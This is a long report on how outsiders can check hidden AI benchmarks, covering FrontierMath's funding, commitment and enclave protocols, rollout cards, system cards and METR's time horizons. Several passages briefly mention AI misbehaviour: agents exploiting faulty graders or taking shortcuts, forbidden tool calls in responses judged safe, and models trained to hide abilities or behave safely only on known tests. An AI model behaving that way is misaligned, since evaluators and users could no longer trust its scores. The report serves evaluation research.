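| Model | Part of FrontierMath | OpenAI has the solutions | Epoch holds them out |
|---|---|---|---|
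| GPT-5.2 Pro | Tier 4 | 18% (5 of 28) | 50% (10 of 20) |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | Tier 4 | 25% | 55% |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | Tiers 1–3 | 52% | 42% |

Epoch saw no evidence of overfitting in GPT-5.2 Pro's results and found neither of GPT-5.4 Pro's differences statistically significant. The comparison for Tiers 1–3 is still compatible with a sizeable advantage, because Epoch holds out the solutions to only 53 of those 290 problems and the 95% interval for the ten-point difference therefore runs from about −5 to +25. In Tier 4, the held-out problems may be easier, which could hide an advantage on the others. Scores for other companies' models on the same two groups would help settle this, since those companies have no access to either. All three comparisons were made before the faulty problems were corrected.

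Epoch has since changed its practice. For Tier 4, it holds out both the questions and the solutions of 20 problems, which meets Romer's objection for that part of the test. Its benchmark page states that OpenAI funded FrontierMath and has exclusive access to some of it. Epoch AI's *Evaluating Gemini 2.5 Deep Think's math capabilities* discloses near the top that Google paid for this study of its own model, and adds that Epoch kept editorial control. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) describes a newer benchmark of 68 mathematical problems that were still open in August 2026. No funder could have had privileged access to the solutions when the benchmark appeared, because nobody was known to have solved the problems.

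The best defence of the original arrangement is that FrontierMath might not exist without it. Epoch says it approached several potential funders before OpenAI provided the money. One LessWrong commenter roughly guessed from job advertisements that the benchmark cost between $400,000 and $2 million. But the need for money does not explain why the funding had to stay secret. Readers who saw the 25% score in December 2024 would have judged it differently if they had known that OpenAI owned the test.

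### Evaluators who also sell training data

A private evaluator can have a conflict of interest even if no developer sees the test. Bansal and Maini (2025), in *Peeking Behind Closed Doors*, discuss companies that sell training data to AI developers and also rank those developers' models. Their main example is Scale AI, which runs a private leaderboard called SEAL and lists OpenAI and Cohere as customers. Such a company has a financial incentive to write tests that suit its clients' models. The paper presents no evidence that Scale has done so.

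Their experiment tests a milder possibility, that the ranking favours clients even when everyone acts in good faith. The people who write a company's training data may also judge the models, and they may prefer answers that resemble their own. GPT-4o stood in for the staff of an imaginary company, Alpha, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet for the staff of another, Beta. Each wrote answers to 10,000 instructions. Bansal and Maini trained Model A on Alpha's answers and Model B on Beta's, had both models answer 805 new questions, and asked GPT-4o and Claude to pick the better answer to each.

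| Judge | Preferred Model A | Preferred Model B | Elo ratings, A and B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpha (GPT-4o) | 407 (50.7%) | 396 (49.3%) | 1003 and 996 |
| Beta (Claude) | 314 (39.1%) | 489 (60.9%) | 959 and 1040 |

Model A was narrowly ahead on Alpha's leaderboard and 81 points behind on Beta's. Bansal and Maini calculate a "self-bias" of 12.9% for GPT-4o and 10.5% for Claude, but both figures come from the same difference of 93 votes, divided by different totals, so they are not separate findings. The judges disagreed in the predicted direction, but the votes cannot show which judge was biased. If Model B's answers really were better 61% of the time, Claude judged fairly and all the bias was GPT-4o's.

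A group of human annotators would probably have more varied tastes than a single language model, so the effect in a real company could be smaller. Taste also matters less when a program grades the result, as in most coding tests, but the evaluator still chooses the tasks. A company that sells practice environments and also writes secret test environments may unintentionally make the two alike, which would give its customers' agents the most relevant practice.

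The companies argue in their defence that a private test is much harder to train for, and that they can afford experts to write it. According to a session description at ICLR, a machine learning conference, private-only benchmarks mean that "contamination becomes impossible by design". This claim is too strong, because providers may log a test and developers can practise on similar tasks. Bansal and Maini do accept, however, that secrecy reduces the risk of contamination.

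Secret tests need not come from companies that sell training data. Truong and colleagues describe how NIST tests face recognition software on images that it withholds from vendors, often even after testing ends. They rate trust in NIST as high because it is a neutral government body, and trust in SEAL as only moderate. Makers of public benchmarks can have conflicts of interest too. OpenAI published SWE-bench Verified and tested its own models on it, but competitors could inspect the tasks and run the test themselves.

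### Studying failures and training on the tasks

Researchers use environments to diagnose agents as well as to rank them. With an open environment, they can change one thing and see whether the agent's behaviour changes. Langosco and colleagues could edit CoinRun, so they moved the coin and discovered that their agent ran past it. If they could only have submitted the agent to a hidden version of the game, they might have received a lower score with no way of telling why.

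Records of an agent's work can also show that it took a shortcut, which changes how its success should be interpreted. While testing GPT-5.4 Pro, Epoch AI noticed that the model had apparently solved one Tier 4 problem by finding a 2011 paper, unknown to the problem's author, that let it skip much of the intended work. Jay Pantone, who wrote two other problems, found that GPT-5.2 Pro had solved them with valid numerical shortcuts he had not intended. Readers know about these cases because Epoch and the problem authors looked for and reported them, but readers cannot check how many of the other successes involved a shortcut.

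When outputs are published, outsiders can make such checks without running the agents again. Zhu and colleagues estimated the inflation on KernelBench by re-examining programs that another team had reported as correct.

Open tasks also give researchers something to train on and a common goal. Truong and colleagues credit public benchmarks with rapid progress, citing the language test GLUE, which models saturated within a year of its launch. A researcher at a small university can train an agent in a public environment and compare it with published results. If the environment is private, only its owner and whoever the owner lets in can do this.

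The strongest reply is that an open benchmark can produce a score that is reproducible but wrong. The do-nothing agent on τ-bench will score 38% no matter how many laboratories rerun the test, but this doesn't show whether it can serve airline customers. To find out what the score means, someone has to examine the tasks and the grader. Publication allows outsiders to do that, but Zhu and colleagues found no acknowledgement of design or implementation weaknesses in 80% of the benchmarks they assessed, all of which were open.

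An evaluator can publish some environments for research and keep others secret for scoring, but the public ones are useful only if they are numerous and varied enough. FrontierMath's 12 public problems, 3.6% of the set, show what the questions look like but are far too few to train on or to study for patterns of failure.

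## Ways to let outsiders check a hidden test

Truong and colleagues want evaluators to keep a test's content private and publish its design. Other researchers have worked on ways to reveal part of the content, release it later, or prove something about it while it stays hidden.

### Private content and public design

Truong and colleagues compare five existing tests with their ideal, and none fully meets it. The SAT comes close because the College Board, which runs it, explains why it tests each skill and publishes studies of how well scores predict college grades. The table gives the paper's ratings of the other four.

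| Test | Privacy of content | Openness of design | Trust in the organisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIST's face recognition tests | Medium to high | Moderate | High |
| Scale AI's SEAL | High | Low to moderate | Moderate |
| Chatbot Arena | Medium to high | Moderate | Medium to high |
| Stanford's HELM | Low | High | High |

HELM (Holistic Evaluation of Language Models) is the most open. It covers 42 scenarios with seven metrics, and Stanford publishes the prompts, the models' outputs and the scoring scripts. Only the medical version withholds some items, to protect patients. NIST publishes its protocols and results but little about specific tasks, and Scale AI names only broad subject areas. The ratings are judgment calls. For example, the paper's text describes SEAL as having a "transparent methodology", but the table rates its design as fairly closed.

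Outsiders can judge some things from a hidden test's design alone. They might notice that a test of web agents leaves out payments, or that the scoring formula counts speed twice. They can also compare scores with outside evidence, as researchers do with SAT scores and college grades. Evaluation developers could provide similar evidence by showing that agents with higher scores do better at real work.

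Outsiders cannot tell from a test's design whether its tasks follow it. Descriptions of FrontierMath and τ-bench would not have revealed the faulty problems in FrontierMath or the faulty grader in τ-bench.

The proposal is also unclear about scoring, because Truong and colleagues class the scoring rules as private but elsewhere list scoring methods among the things to publish. OpenAI found the problems in the ARC-AGI-3 harness, which is a reason to publish as much of the machinery as possible.

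Some people reject the compromise. According to Truong and colleagues, advocates of full openness argue that any hidden part can conceal bias and gives an advantage to whoever has privileged access. They would deal with contamination by continually adding new tasks. Advocates of private-only tests, such as the organisers of the session at ICLR, reply that developers optimise for any public test and then report only their best results. But Cruz and Aji point out in *LLM Olympiad* (2026) that secrecy doesn't prevent selective reporting. Wohnig, Cheng and colleagues object in *Benchmarking is Broken* (2025) that a private test also gives its owner sole control over access, updates and scoring.

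### Public samples

A public sample that matches the hidden set in difficulty and construction can help detect overfitting, because an agent tuned to the sample will score higher on it than on the hidden set. Cruz and Aji cite GSM1k, a set of new school mathematics problems written to mirror the public set GSM8K. Models in the Phi and Mistral families had up to 13% lower accuracy on the new problems. The comparison is less reliable when the two sets match less closely, and Recht and colleagues found with ImageNet that a close match is hard to achieve.

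A sample can also show how good the hidden tasks are, but only if nobody has picked the best ones. Rajore, Chandran and colleagues (2024) suggest in *TRUCE* that an auditor choose at random which tasks the owner must reveal. If a share α of the tasks is sound, the chance that k random tasks are all sound is about α^k. For α = 0.95 and k = 100, this is 0.006, so an auditor who finds that all 100 random tasks are sound can be confident that at least 95% of the whole set is sound.

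Many agent tests have 100 tasks or fewer, so revealing 100 would expose the whole test. A random sample of ten can show that a test has many faulty tasks, but finding no faults in the sample doesn't establish that the test is good. The sample would include at least one faulty task 99.6% of the time if 42% of the test's tasks were faulty, as in the original FrontierMath, but only 40% of the time if 5% were.

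A dishonest owner could show the auditor one set of tasks and test models on another. To prevent this, Rajore and colleagues propose cryptographic commitments, which fix each task's contents without revealing them. The owner gives the auditor one commitment per task, then reveals only the tasks the auditor chooses. A commitment is usually a hash, a short code calculated from a file. The same file always gives the same hash, and nobody knows a practical way to find a different file with that hash. The owner must also give the same commitments to the model companies and prove that the test used the committed tasks.

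Readers still have to trust that the auditor chose at random. *Verifiable Random Sampling of Private Data Without a Trusted Single Party* (Karamuk, Glinka and Wolff, 2026) replaces the auditor's choice with a public random number. The owner first registers the hashes with several independent servers. The random number then determines which items the owner must open. It comes from a network of computers that publishes a new one every three seconds, and the owner can't know it when registering the hashes.

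An owner who dislikes the draw might secretly register the data again and publish only a favourable result. Suppose ten of 1,000 items are bad and the protocol opens 10% of them. A single draw misses all the bad items about 35% of the time, but an owner with five secret attempts can get a sample with no bad items 88% of the time. Karamuk and colleagues therefore have the servers accept only one commitment under a name agreed in advance, and they count a commitment that the owner fails to open as a failed audit. The protocol proves that the sample fairly represents the registered items, but it cannot show whether the owner left some items out.

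### Release after retirement

An evaluator who publishes everything after the test, as the Melting Pot organisers did, lets outsiders examine the tasks and graders that produced the scores.

Cruz and Aji propose an event where organisers would collect tasks through an open call and keep even the types of task secret until it ended. The organisers would publish the rules, budgets and scoring method in advance, along with a hash of the encrypted task archive so that outsiders could detect any change to the tasks. Developers would submit their models before seeing any tasks, and the organisers would run every entry in the same harness. If they found a scoring bug, they would disclose it and rerun all the entries. After the event, they would release the tasks, code and harness.

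No one has piloted the proposal, and Cruz and Aji acknowledge that the results of a small event would depend heavily on which skills the organisers happened to test. Each event also needs new tasks. Delayed release comes too late for anyone who has already acted on a score, and if a company has withdrawn its model by then, outsiders can inspect the test but can't repeat the run.

Evaluators can release hidden tasks gradually rather than all at once. Wohnig and colleagues propose replacing a fixed fraction of the questions in each round, and could then publish the retired ones. The questions that remain give some basis for comparing rounds. *ClawProBench* (Xiao, 2026) labels how exposed the tasks are and records which have been retired, so that readers can tell how much familiarity with the tasks might have raised a score.

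### Test servers and auditors

With a test server, developers submit their agents, and the evaluator runs them on the hidden tasks and returns a score. This guarantees that all agents are tested with the same harness. If an agent runs entirely on the evaluator's machines, the tasks also never reach a model company. The General Video Game AI and Melting Pot contests worked this way.

If anyone can submit, outsiders can also probe the grader, for instance by submitting an agent that does nothing. However, the submission limits that protect a test from overfitting also reduce how many of these checks outsiders can run.

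Companies rarely hand over their leading models, so Cruz and Aji would let them take part through their own servers. Cruz and Aji would report those results separately, as less certain, because a company could change the model during the test or pass requests to another system. The evaluator could repeat some tasks and look for inconsistent answers. That might reveal a large change, but Cruz and Aji accept that it can't rule out a company secretly passing requests to another system.

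Independent auditors with full access can read the tasks, run the grader and compare scores with trajectories. Everyone else learns only their conclusions, so an audit's value depends on the auditors' skill, independence and time, and on what they are asked to check. ARC Prize's academic reviewers, for example, are not asked to check individual results. Each auditor is also another person who could leak the test. Rajore and colleagues note that if an auditor can write a check as a program, it can run on the hidden tasks and reveal only the result, without the auditor seeing the test. The program might check that a known solution to each task passes that task's tests, or that an agent that does nothing fails them. Whether outside auditors have any right to full access is partly a legal question.

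### Trajectories and rollout cards

Publishing trajectories lets outsiders recalculate a score and see how the agent earned it. *Rollout Cards* (Masters, Liu and Albrecht, 2026) examined how 50 popular software repositories for training and testing agents handle runs that crash, return an error or never start. None reported the number of such runs beside the headline score. Of the 51 procedures audited (one repository had two), 31 dropped failed runs without a visible count, 11 included them in the score, and nine recorded them somewhere less prominent.

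Whether missing answers count as failures can change a comparison between agents. Masters and colleagues examined SWE-bench Verified results for two agents built on GPT-4o. SWE-agent submitted no repair for 50 of the 500 tasks, and Agentless submitted none for four. The gap between their scores is 15.6 points if missing repairs count as failures and 13.3 points if they are excluded.

Other scoring rules affect results more. On MLE-Bench, which uses Kaggle competitions as tasks, the same archived submissions had a pass rate of 34.2% when passing meant beating the median competitor and 13.3% when it meant winning a gold medal. On τ-bench, switching between graders changed scores by up to 16.9 points and reversed the ranking of GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Both rules in such a pair may be valid, but readers need to know which one produced the score.

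Masters and colleagues propose a format called a rollout card for publishing the record of a run and the rules used to score it. The record includes the task, the agent's actions, the environment's responses, timings and failures. The card also lists what each analysis left out. Other researchers can use these records to ask questions the original evaluators did not. For example, Masters and colleagues examined data from GAP, a safety test for agents that use tools, and found that the agent had made a forbidden tool call in 1,002 of the 4,855 responses (20.6%) whose text was judged safe.

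A complete card would reveal a hidden task, so the format allows redacted cards, cards with restricted access and cards that contain only summary data, as long as they state what is missing. For a hidden test, an evaluator could give each task a code number and publish the outcome of every run, with the reason for any failure. Outsiders could then repeat the SWE-bench calculation without seeing the tasks, but repeating the τ-bench comparison would require the agents' actions. For ClawProBench, Xiao publishes summaries and evidence of failed checks, but not the raw transcripts.

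Outsiders can't tell whether the redacted parts contain only task material, and no card can prove that the evaluator included every run.

### Hiding the model and the test from each other

A company that won't release its model and an evaluator who won't release the tasks can still test the model without showing each other their material. Rajore and colleagues built a system that does this in two ways. One is an enclave, a protected part of a computer whose memory the hardware encrypts, so even the computer's owner can't read it. The other is secure multi-party computation, in which two computers exchange scrambled messages and jointly calculate a result without revealing their data to each other.

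Multi-party computation is far slower than an enclave. Running the language model Llama 2 7B took about 0.053 seconds per sample on an ordinary machine, 0.054 seconds in an enclave and 12.3 seconds with multi-party computation. Testing it on 5,153 samples with multi-party computation would require about 199,000 gigabytes of communication, or 39 gigabytes per sample. These timings are from 2024 and are for samples of only 100 tokens (words or parts of words). An agent may process thousands of times as much text in one task, so enclaves are the more realistic option for agents.

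In *Double Blind Evals*, Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026) describe what they believe is the first test of this kind to protect both one organisation's proprietary model and another's secret benchmark. They ran Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite on unused prompts from AILuminate, a safety benchmark from the industry consortium MLCommons. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) encrypted the prompts and judged the outputs. Singapore's AI Safety Institute tested the same model on its own private prompts. A 2024 trial with Anthropic and the UK's AI Safety Institute used only GPT-2, a small, older model, and five rows of data.

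The procedure works roughly like this:

1. One party starts an enclave on a cloud computer.
2. The enclave calculates a hash of the software it is running and signs it with a key derived from secrets that the manufacturer built into the chip.
3. Each party checks the signature and compares the hash with that of the software they agreed to use.
4. The company uploads its model and the evaluator uploads the prompts, both encrypted.
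5. Once both have approved the code, the enclave runs the test and sends the results to whoever is meant to receive them.

The signed hash, called an attestation, shows that the agreed software is running. The protection holds if the software has no leak and the cloud provider and chip manufacturer do not collude against the users. But in this trial, Google owned the model, provided the cloud computer and verified the attestation. AVERI could not inspect all of Google's code for running the model because some of it was proprietary. Outsiders also could not rebuild the enclave's operating system to check its hash. Trask and colleagues, many of whom work at Google, acknowledge these gaps. The trial shows that the method can be used with a commercial model, but AVERI still had to trust Google to a large extent.

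An enclave can't show that the prompts are good, and the attestation alone doesn't prove that the company uploaded the same model it offers to customers. Both 2026 tests used prompts, but an agent evaluation would also have to put the environment, tools and any co-players inside the enclave or control the connection to them. The largest models need many linked processors, which Trask and colleagues plan to try next. They found that legal agreements and code review were a bigger obstacle than computing cost.

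This kind of privacy could be especially useful in safety testing. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) notes that a developer who knew the tasks could train a model to hide its abilities on them, or to behave safely only on them.

### Committing to a seed

When a program generates the environments, an evaluator can keep them secret during the test and let everyone recreate them afterwards. Suppose the program builds simulated warehouses in which agents must find parcels, and the evaluator wants 100 of them:

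1. The evaluator publishes the generator, the harness and the grader, with exact software versions.
2. The evaluator picks a secret random seed s and a long random number r, called a salt, and publishes the hash c = SHA-256(s ‖ r). SHA-256 is a standard hash function, and ‖ means that the two numbers are joined together.
3. Developers submit their final agents.
4. The evaluator generates 100 warehouses from s, runs every agent in them and publishes the scores.
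5. The evaluator publishes s and r.
6. Anyone can hash s and r, check that the result is c, and regenerate the warehouses.

The salt stops people from guessing the seed. Without it, if the generator accepted only a million seeds, anyone could hash them all and see which one gave c. A salt of 256 random bits, the length *ReplayAudit* (2026) uses for sealed records of model training, makes that search infeasible. But the salt doesn't protect the warehouses. An agent that could run the public generator could try all million seeds until one reproduced what it saw, then look up where the parcels were. The generator should therefore accept far more seeds than anyone could try.

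Regeneration also requires a program that always gives the same output for the same seed. Shah and Ozgur (2026), in *Synthetic Web*, test agents on miniature versions of the internet, with 15,476 articles in all. They fix the random seeds and say that other researchers can obtain identical environments. But GPT-5 writes the articles and might write them differently next time, and OpenAI may eventually withdraw the model. With a generator like this, the evaluator should commit to a hash of the finished files and publish the files later.

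If the hashes match, the evaluator chose the seed before publishing c and did not replace it afterwards, but the choice may still have been unfair. Suppose an agent can solve half of the warehouses the generator can produce. Its score on 100 random ones has a standard error of five percentage points. An evaluator who secretly tried 1,000 seeds before committing could expect to find one on which the agent scored about 66%.

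The match also doesn't show that the seed stayed secret, because the evaluator could have told a favoured developer the seed without changing c. The evaluator could also have used a different seed for some of the agents, or invented their results. *ReplayAudit* similarly warns, about its own records, that a valid hash alone does not certify that a computation took place. Trajectories help here because outsiders can check that what each agent saw matches the regenerated warehouses. Software running in an enclave could also check the seed against c before starting, much as Rajore and colleagues suggest for a committed set of questions.

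Outsiders with access to the agent can rerun a few environments instead of all of them. If someone has inflated a score by ten points, at least 10% of the individual results must be false, and 30 randomly chosen environments will include at least one false result 96% of the time. Couteau, Melissaris and Paris (2026) develop this kind of spot check into formal proofs in *Interactive Proofs of Proximity for Model Evaluation*. Their method allows for honest disagreement between two graders, but it is meant to catch only exaggerations more than twice as large as the average disagreement. Agents that behave differently from run to run cause similar disagreement, so a small exaggeration would be hard to prove.

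### A seed that nobody chose

The evaluator can't pick a convenient seed if part of it comes from someone else after the commitment. In this version, the evaluator commits to s as before and waits until developers have submitted their agents. A public draw, such as a lottery, then produces a number p, and the generator uses SHA-256(s ‖ p) as its seed.

With two-digit numbers, the evaluator might seal 62 in an envelope before the lottery produces 71. The seed is 33, the last two digits of their sum, 133. The evaluator could not have aimed for 33 because they sealed their number before the draw, and the developers can't work out the seed while the envelope is sealed. After the test, the evaluator opens the envelope and anyone can check the sum.

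Drawing the seed after developers submit their agents also makes a leak less useful, because nobody could have tuned an agent to a seed that did not yet exist. But if a model stays on a company's servers, the evaluator has to trust the company's claim that it did not change the model after the draw.

Developers can supply p themselves instead of relying on a lottery. Each developer commits to a random number. Once all the commitments are public, they reveal the numbers and hash them together. One honest participant is enough to make the result unpredictable, but the last person to reveal can calculate the outcome first and withhold their number if the outcome is unfavorable. *Commit-Reveal²* (2025) addresses this by requiring a deposit and setting the order of the final reveals only after everyone has committed. The evaluator's own number stays sealed until the test is over.

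An evaluator might still cancel a test that was going badly and restart with a new seed. Karamuk and colleagues' rules would work here too. The evaluator would make one commitment for each announced test and fail the audit if it never opened that commitment. A fair draw also can't make up for anything the generator leaves out.

The table shows which checks each technique allows people outside the evaluator's organisation to make.

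| Technique | Rerun the same test | Reanalyse the records | Repeat on new environments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public design | No | No | Yes, by building a rival test |
| Matched public sample | On the sample only | On the sample only | Yes, with the sample as a guide |
| Release after retirement | Yes, while the agents are available | Yes, if the evaluator releases them | Yes |
| Test server | Developers can resubmit their own agents | Only what the server returns | No |
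| Independent auditors | The auditors can | The auditors can | Only if the auditors build new ones |
| Rollout cards | Only if they include the environment | Yes, except for redacted parts | No |
| Secure hardware | Only if both parties agree | Only what the parties release | No |
| Public generator with committed seed | Yes, after the reveal | Yes, if the evaluator releases them | Yes, from the same generator |

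## What laboratories and evaluators disclose

AI companies usually release each major model with a system card, a technical report on how they built and tested the model. The card is often the only available account of tests that nobody else can run. Outside evaluators publish their own reports, but often under agreements that let the company edit or redact them.

### System cards

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, dated 1 September, covers two versions of one model. Fable has stricter safeguards, and Mythos is for vetted users. Anthropic ran most of the tests itself and notes which version it used. It took most scores for rival models from their developers' reports or public leaderboards, so score differences between companies' models may also reflect differences between harnesses.

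In the card, Anthropic reports agentic search results on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions, and includes the blocklist it used in an appendix. Outsiders can check whether that list covers the sites known to host the answers, such as the Hugging Face copies that Han and colleagues found in 2025.

One safety test measured how well the model could run an influence campaign. Anthropic tested a version without safeguards, which scored in the range associated with the second tier of the company's threshold for harmful manipulation. Anthropic called the result inconclusive because the test appears saturated and its targets are simulated people. Outsiders can weigh that argument without seeing the scenarios, but they can't check how closely the simulated people resemble real ones.

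Anthropic averaged its scores over five trials, according to Digital Applied's *Claude Fable 5 & Mythos 5* (2026), a vendor's reading of the June card.

OpenAI published the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* on 3 September 2026 and revised it six days later. The revision clarifies which alignment tests OpenAI built after training the model. It also explains how a "honeypot" test, which tempts the model to misbehave, relates to the training and to the July break-in at Hugging Face. When a test was built matters because a test that developers already had during training is closer to a tuning environment than to a held-out one. OpenAI added that seeing no failures does not establish that the model is reliable in other settings.

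Companies also correct their cards. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4.5 originally stated that the company had trained only on the public training set of ARC-AGI-1. In a correction dated 24 November, Anthropic said it had trained on a reshuffled mix of the public training and test sets. It also replaced a chart of public test scores with the semi-private scores from ARC Prize, and said it had not trained on the semi-private set. Readers of only the first version would have taken the public scores for results on unseen puzzles. Outsiders could not directly discover the mistake, because only Anthropic knew what was in the training data.

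The table lists one capability test and one safety test for each of three companies. It includes tests by outsiders, which for Google are better documented than the company's own.

| Company | Capability test | Safety test |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Humanity's Last Exam (card of 1 September 2026). Anthropic publishes its blocklist. | Influence campaigns (same card). Anthropic gives the model version, the type of target and its reason for calling the result inconclusive. |
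| OpenAI | ARC-AGI-3 (September 2026). ARC Prize ran the test and published the harness, scoring formula and cost, but not the games. | Honeypot test (card revised 9 September 2026). OpenAI explains how the test relates to training. |
| Google | ARC-AGI-3 (October 2026). ARC Prize ran it on the same hidden games and reported scores for two harnesses. | Assessment of the risk from AI agents inside the company (February to March 2026). An outside evaluator ran it and stated whether redactions affected its conclusions. |

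The outside evaluator in the last row is METR, a nonprofit that studies dangerous capabilities in AI systems. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes a pilot in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part.

Other outsiders review the system cards. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* compares the June card with four earlier Anthropic cards and with cards from OpenAI and Google, looking at how transparent and verifiable they are. A review like this can show what a company left out, but not whether its reported scores are right.

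### METR's tasks and the UK institute's software

METR's best-known measure is the time horizon, the length of task at which an agent is expected to succeed half the time. Length here means how long a skilled person would need. In a March post on modelling assumptions, METR (2026) sets out the formula, which can be written as

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β),

where p is the agent's chance of success, t is the time a person needs, h is the time horizon, and β controls how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. If h is 12 hours and β is 0.6, the agent should complete half of the 12-hour tasks and about 82% of the one-hour tasks.

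The suite behind these estimates had 228 tasks. METR had published the text and solutions of 34 (15%): one of the 66 shortest tasks, 28 of the 157 in a middle group called HCAST, and all five in RE-Bench, a set of long machine learning problems. The public listings include a request that developers not train on these tasks. The private tasks are semi-private in ARC Prize's sense, and METR, like ARC Prize, requires model providers to retain no data from them.

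The March post compares results with and without the public tasks. For most models, leaving them out changed the time horizon by no more than 5 to 10%. For Claude Opus 4.6, the time horizon fell by 40%, from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. The RE-Bench tasks caused almost all of this drop. On four of them, the success rate rose from 0% to 100%, 25% to 100%, 25% to 86% and 50% to 100% between Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6.

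Training on the published tasks would produce that pattern. METR asked Anthropic, which said it had not trained on any of them. Another explanation, given in the post, is that Opus 4.6 is particularly good at optimisation problems, such as the RE-Bench tasks. The data cannot show which explanation is correct, because METR had no private RE-Bench tasks to compare with the published ones. If it had kept two of the five tasks private, a large difference between the two groups would at least have been a warning sign.

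Although most of the tasks are private, METR publishes its analysis code and raw data. The March post shows how much people can learn from these alone. METR had recently fixed a modelling mistake, which lowered recent models' time horizons by up to 20%. Other reasonable ways to fit the curve would lower them by up to 35%. In one check, METR counted every task shorter than 15 minutes as a success for Opus 4.6. This improved the model's record but lowered its time horizon from 12 hours to nine, because the curve could now drop more steeply. Anyone with the data can find oddities like this, but they would need to see the tasks to find faulty ones.

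METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how METR runs its tests. Staff choose and adjust the harness on a small development set, then run the agent six times on each task in a larger test set. METR uses both software and people to look for runs in which the agent cheated, and several reviewers decide whether to rescore those runs. METR does not promise to test every model. When it last updated the page, in May 2026, it had no results for GPT-5.5 or Claude Opus 4.7, among others. It publishes a model's time horizon once the model is public and METR is confident in its estimate.

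Even a description of the tasks can help developers prepare. *How to game the METR plot* points out that the HCAST paper describes every task and its estimated length. Many of the tasks in some length ranges are cybersecurity contests, so a company could raise its model's time horizon by training on them. The model would gain a real skill, but the result would mislead readers who took the time horizon as a measure of software work in general. METR could avoid this by publishing less about its tasks, but then outsiders could not see how much the result depends on cybersecurity.

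By May, METR was warning that estimates above 16 hours were unreliable, because the suite had too few hard tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues report newer results for public models in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR added tasks that it estimates would take people far longer than the earlier ones, along with more open-ended tasks that call for judgment. In one of the open-ended tasks, models designed new AI evaluations, none of which METR's staff considered useful. Publishing such a task would not make the result reproducible, because other experts might disagree with METR's staff. Outsiders could check the verdict only if METR published the models' designs and its reasons for rejecting them.

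The UK's AI Security Institute, called the AI Safety Institute until 2025, gives away Inspect, its software for running evaluations, but keeps most of its own tests private. Outsiders can look for faults in the software, as OpenAI did with the ARC-AGI-3 harness, but not in the private tests. In a 2024 statement of its approach, the institute said it would publish selected results but keep the details of its methods confidential so that nobody could manipulate the tests. Inspect makes results easier to share because it records runs in a format that other tools can read. Some of the institute's findings appear in companies' own reports. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists a section on the institute's testing in Anthropic's card of 9 November.

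### Tests that could help an attacker

Evaluators have another reason to withhold biological, chemical and cyber tests, which is that the contents could help someone cause harm. A question about how to make a pathogen more dangerous, with an expert-checked answer, amounts to instructions. A cyber task may contain an unpatched flaw in real software and a working method of attack. This risk would exist even if no developer ever trained on a test, and it extends to parts that evaluators might otherwise publish. A marking scheme for a biology task can list the steps a person has to get right, and the trajectory of a successful cyberattack shows how to repeat it.

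Some tasks stay secret after they have stopped being dangerous. A software flaw becomes much less useful to attackers once people have installed the patch, so an evaluator could publish an old cyber task after a safe interval. A similar delay would not make it safe to publish instructions for making a weapon.

The argument for secrecy is much weaker for methods and overall results. An attacker learns almost nothing from the number of tasks, how the evaluator chose them, how often the graders agreed, or how people performed without AI. Anthropic's November card, which Mowshowitz quotes, shows how much a company can publish about such a test without helping anyone carry out the work. Teams spent up to 16 hours on a scenario about either bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria) or rare earths. In the bacteriophage scenario, 13 of the 16 participants said they could not have finished in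 that time without Claude Mythos 5.2. Graders estimated that reproducing the submissions without the model would take 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for Claude Opus 5.5. No report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility.

Mowshowitz agrees with Anthropic that the model had not reached the company's second threshold for biological risk, at which a model could substitute for rare experts. But he asks what result would have shown that it had. Without knowing that result, readers can see that the numbers have risen since the last model but not how close they are to the threshold. Anthropic could state the result in advance without revealing the tasks, although developers who knew it might be tempted to keep a model just below it.

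Very detailed results carry some risk. If an evaluator reported how well a model did at each stage of making a weapon, an attacker could see where AI would help most. The evaluator could instead combine stages in the public report and give the full breakdown to a government.

Companies also withhold material unrelated to weapons. Before METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) appeared on 5 November, Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative. It described the redactions as protecting confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers. The redactions may be justified on safety grounds if faster competitors would be more dangerous, but they also protect the company's commercial advantage, and readers cannot tell how much each motive contributed.

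### What the rules require

The European Union and California require some large developers to assess severe risks, but neither requires them to publish their test tasks. The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for companies to show that they comply with the AI Act. Its safety chapter applies to providers of the most capable models, which the Act classes as posing systemic risk. California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier AI Act, took effect in January 2026. It covers developers that have used more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train a model, and most of its duties apply only to those with annual revenue above $500 million.

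| Rules | What the authorities receive | What the public receives |
|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | The AI Office receives the company's safety framework and a report on each model, with samples of its outputs or trajectories from each relevant evaluation | Summaries, where these are needed to assess or reduce systemic risk |
| California's SB 53 | The Office of Emergency Services receives summaries of risk assessments for models used inside the company | The safety framework, and a report with each new model that summarises the risk assessments and any part outside evaluators played |

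The European code asks for at least five random samples from each relevant evaluation, and officials can request more. This disclosure is unusually useful for agent evaluations because an official reading five trajectories might notice, for example, that the grader accepts empty replies. The official would probably miss a rare fault, since a problem affecting one run in 20 would appear in a sample of five only about 23% of the time. The public does not normally see these samples.

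The code also calls for independent external evaluators, with exceptions for models similar to ones already shown to be safe and for companies that cannot find qualified evaluators. SB 53 requires companies to disclose how far outsiders were involved, but does not require outside testing. The law lets companies redact trade secrets and material whose release would endanger public safety, cybersecurity or national security. They must then describe the nature of the redactions and the reasons for them, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted version for five years. Anthropic names both sets of rules in its September card and says a single compliance framework covers them.

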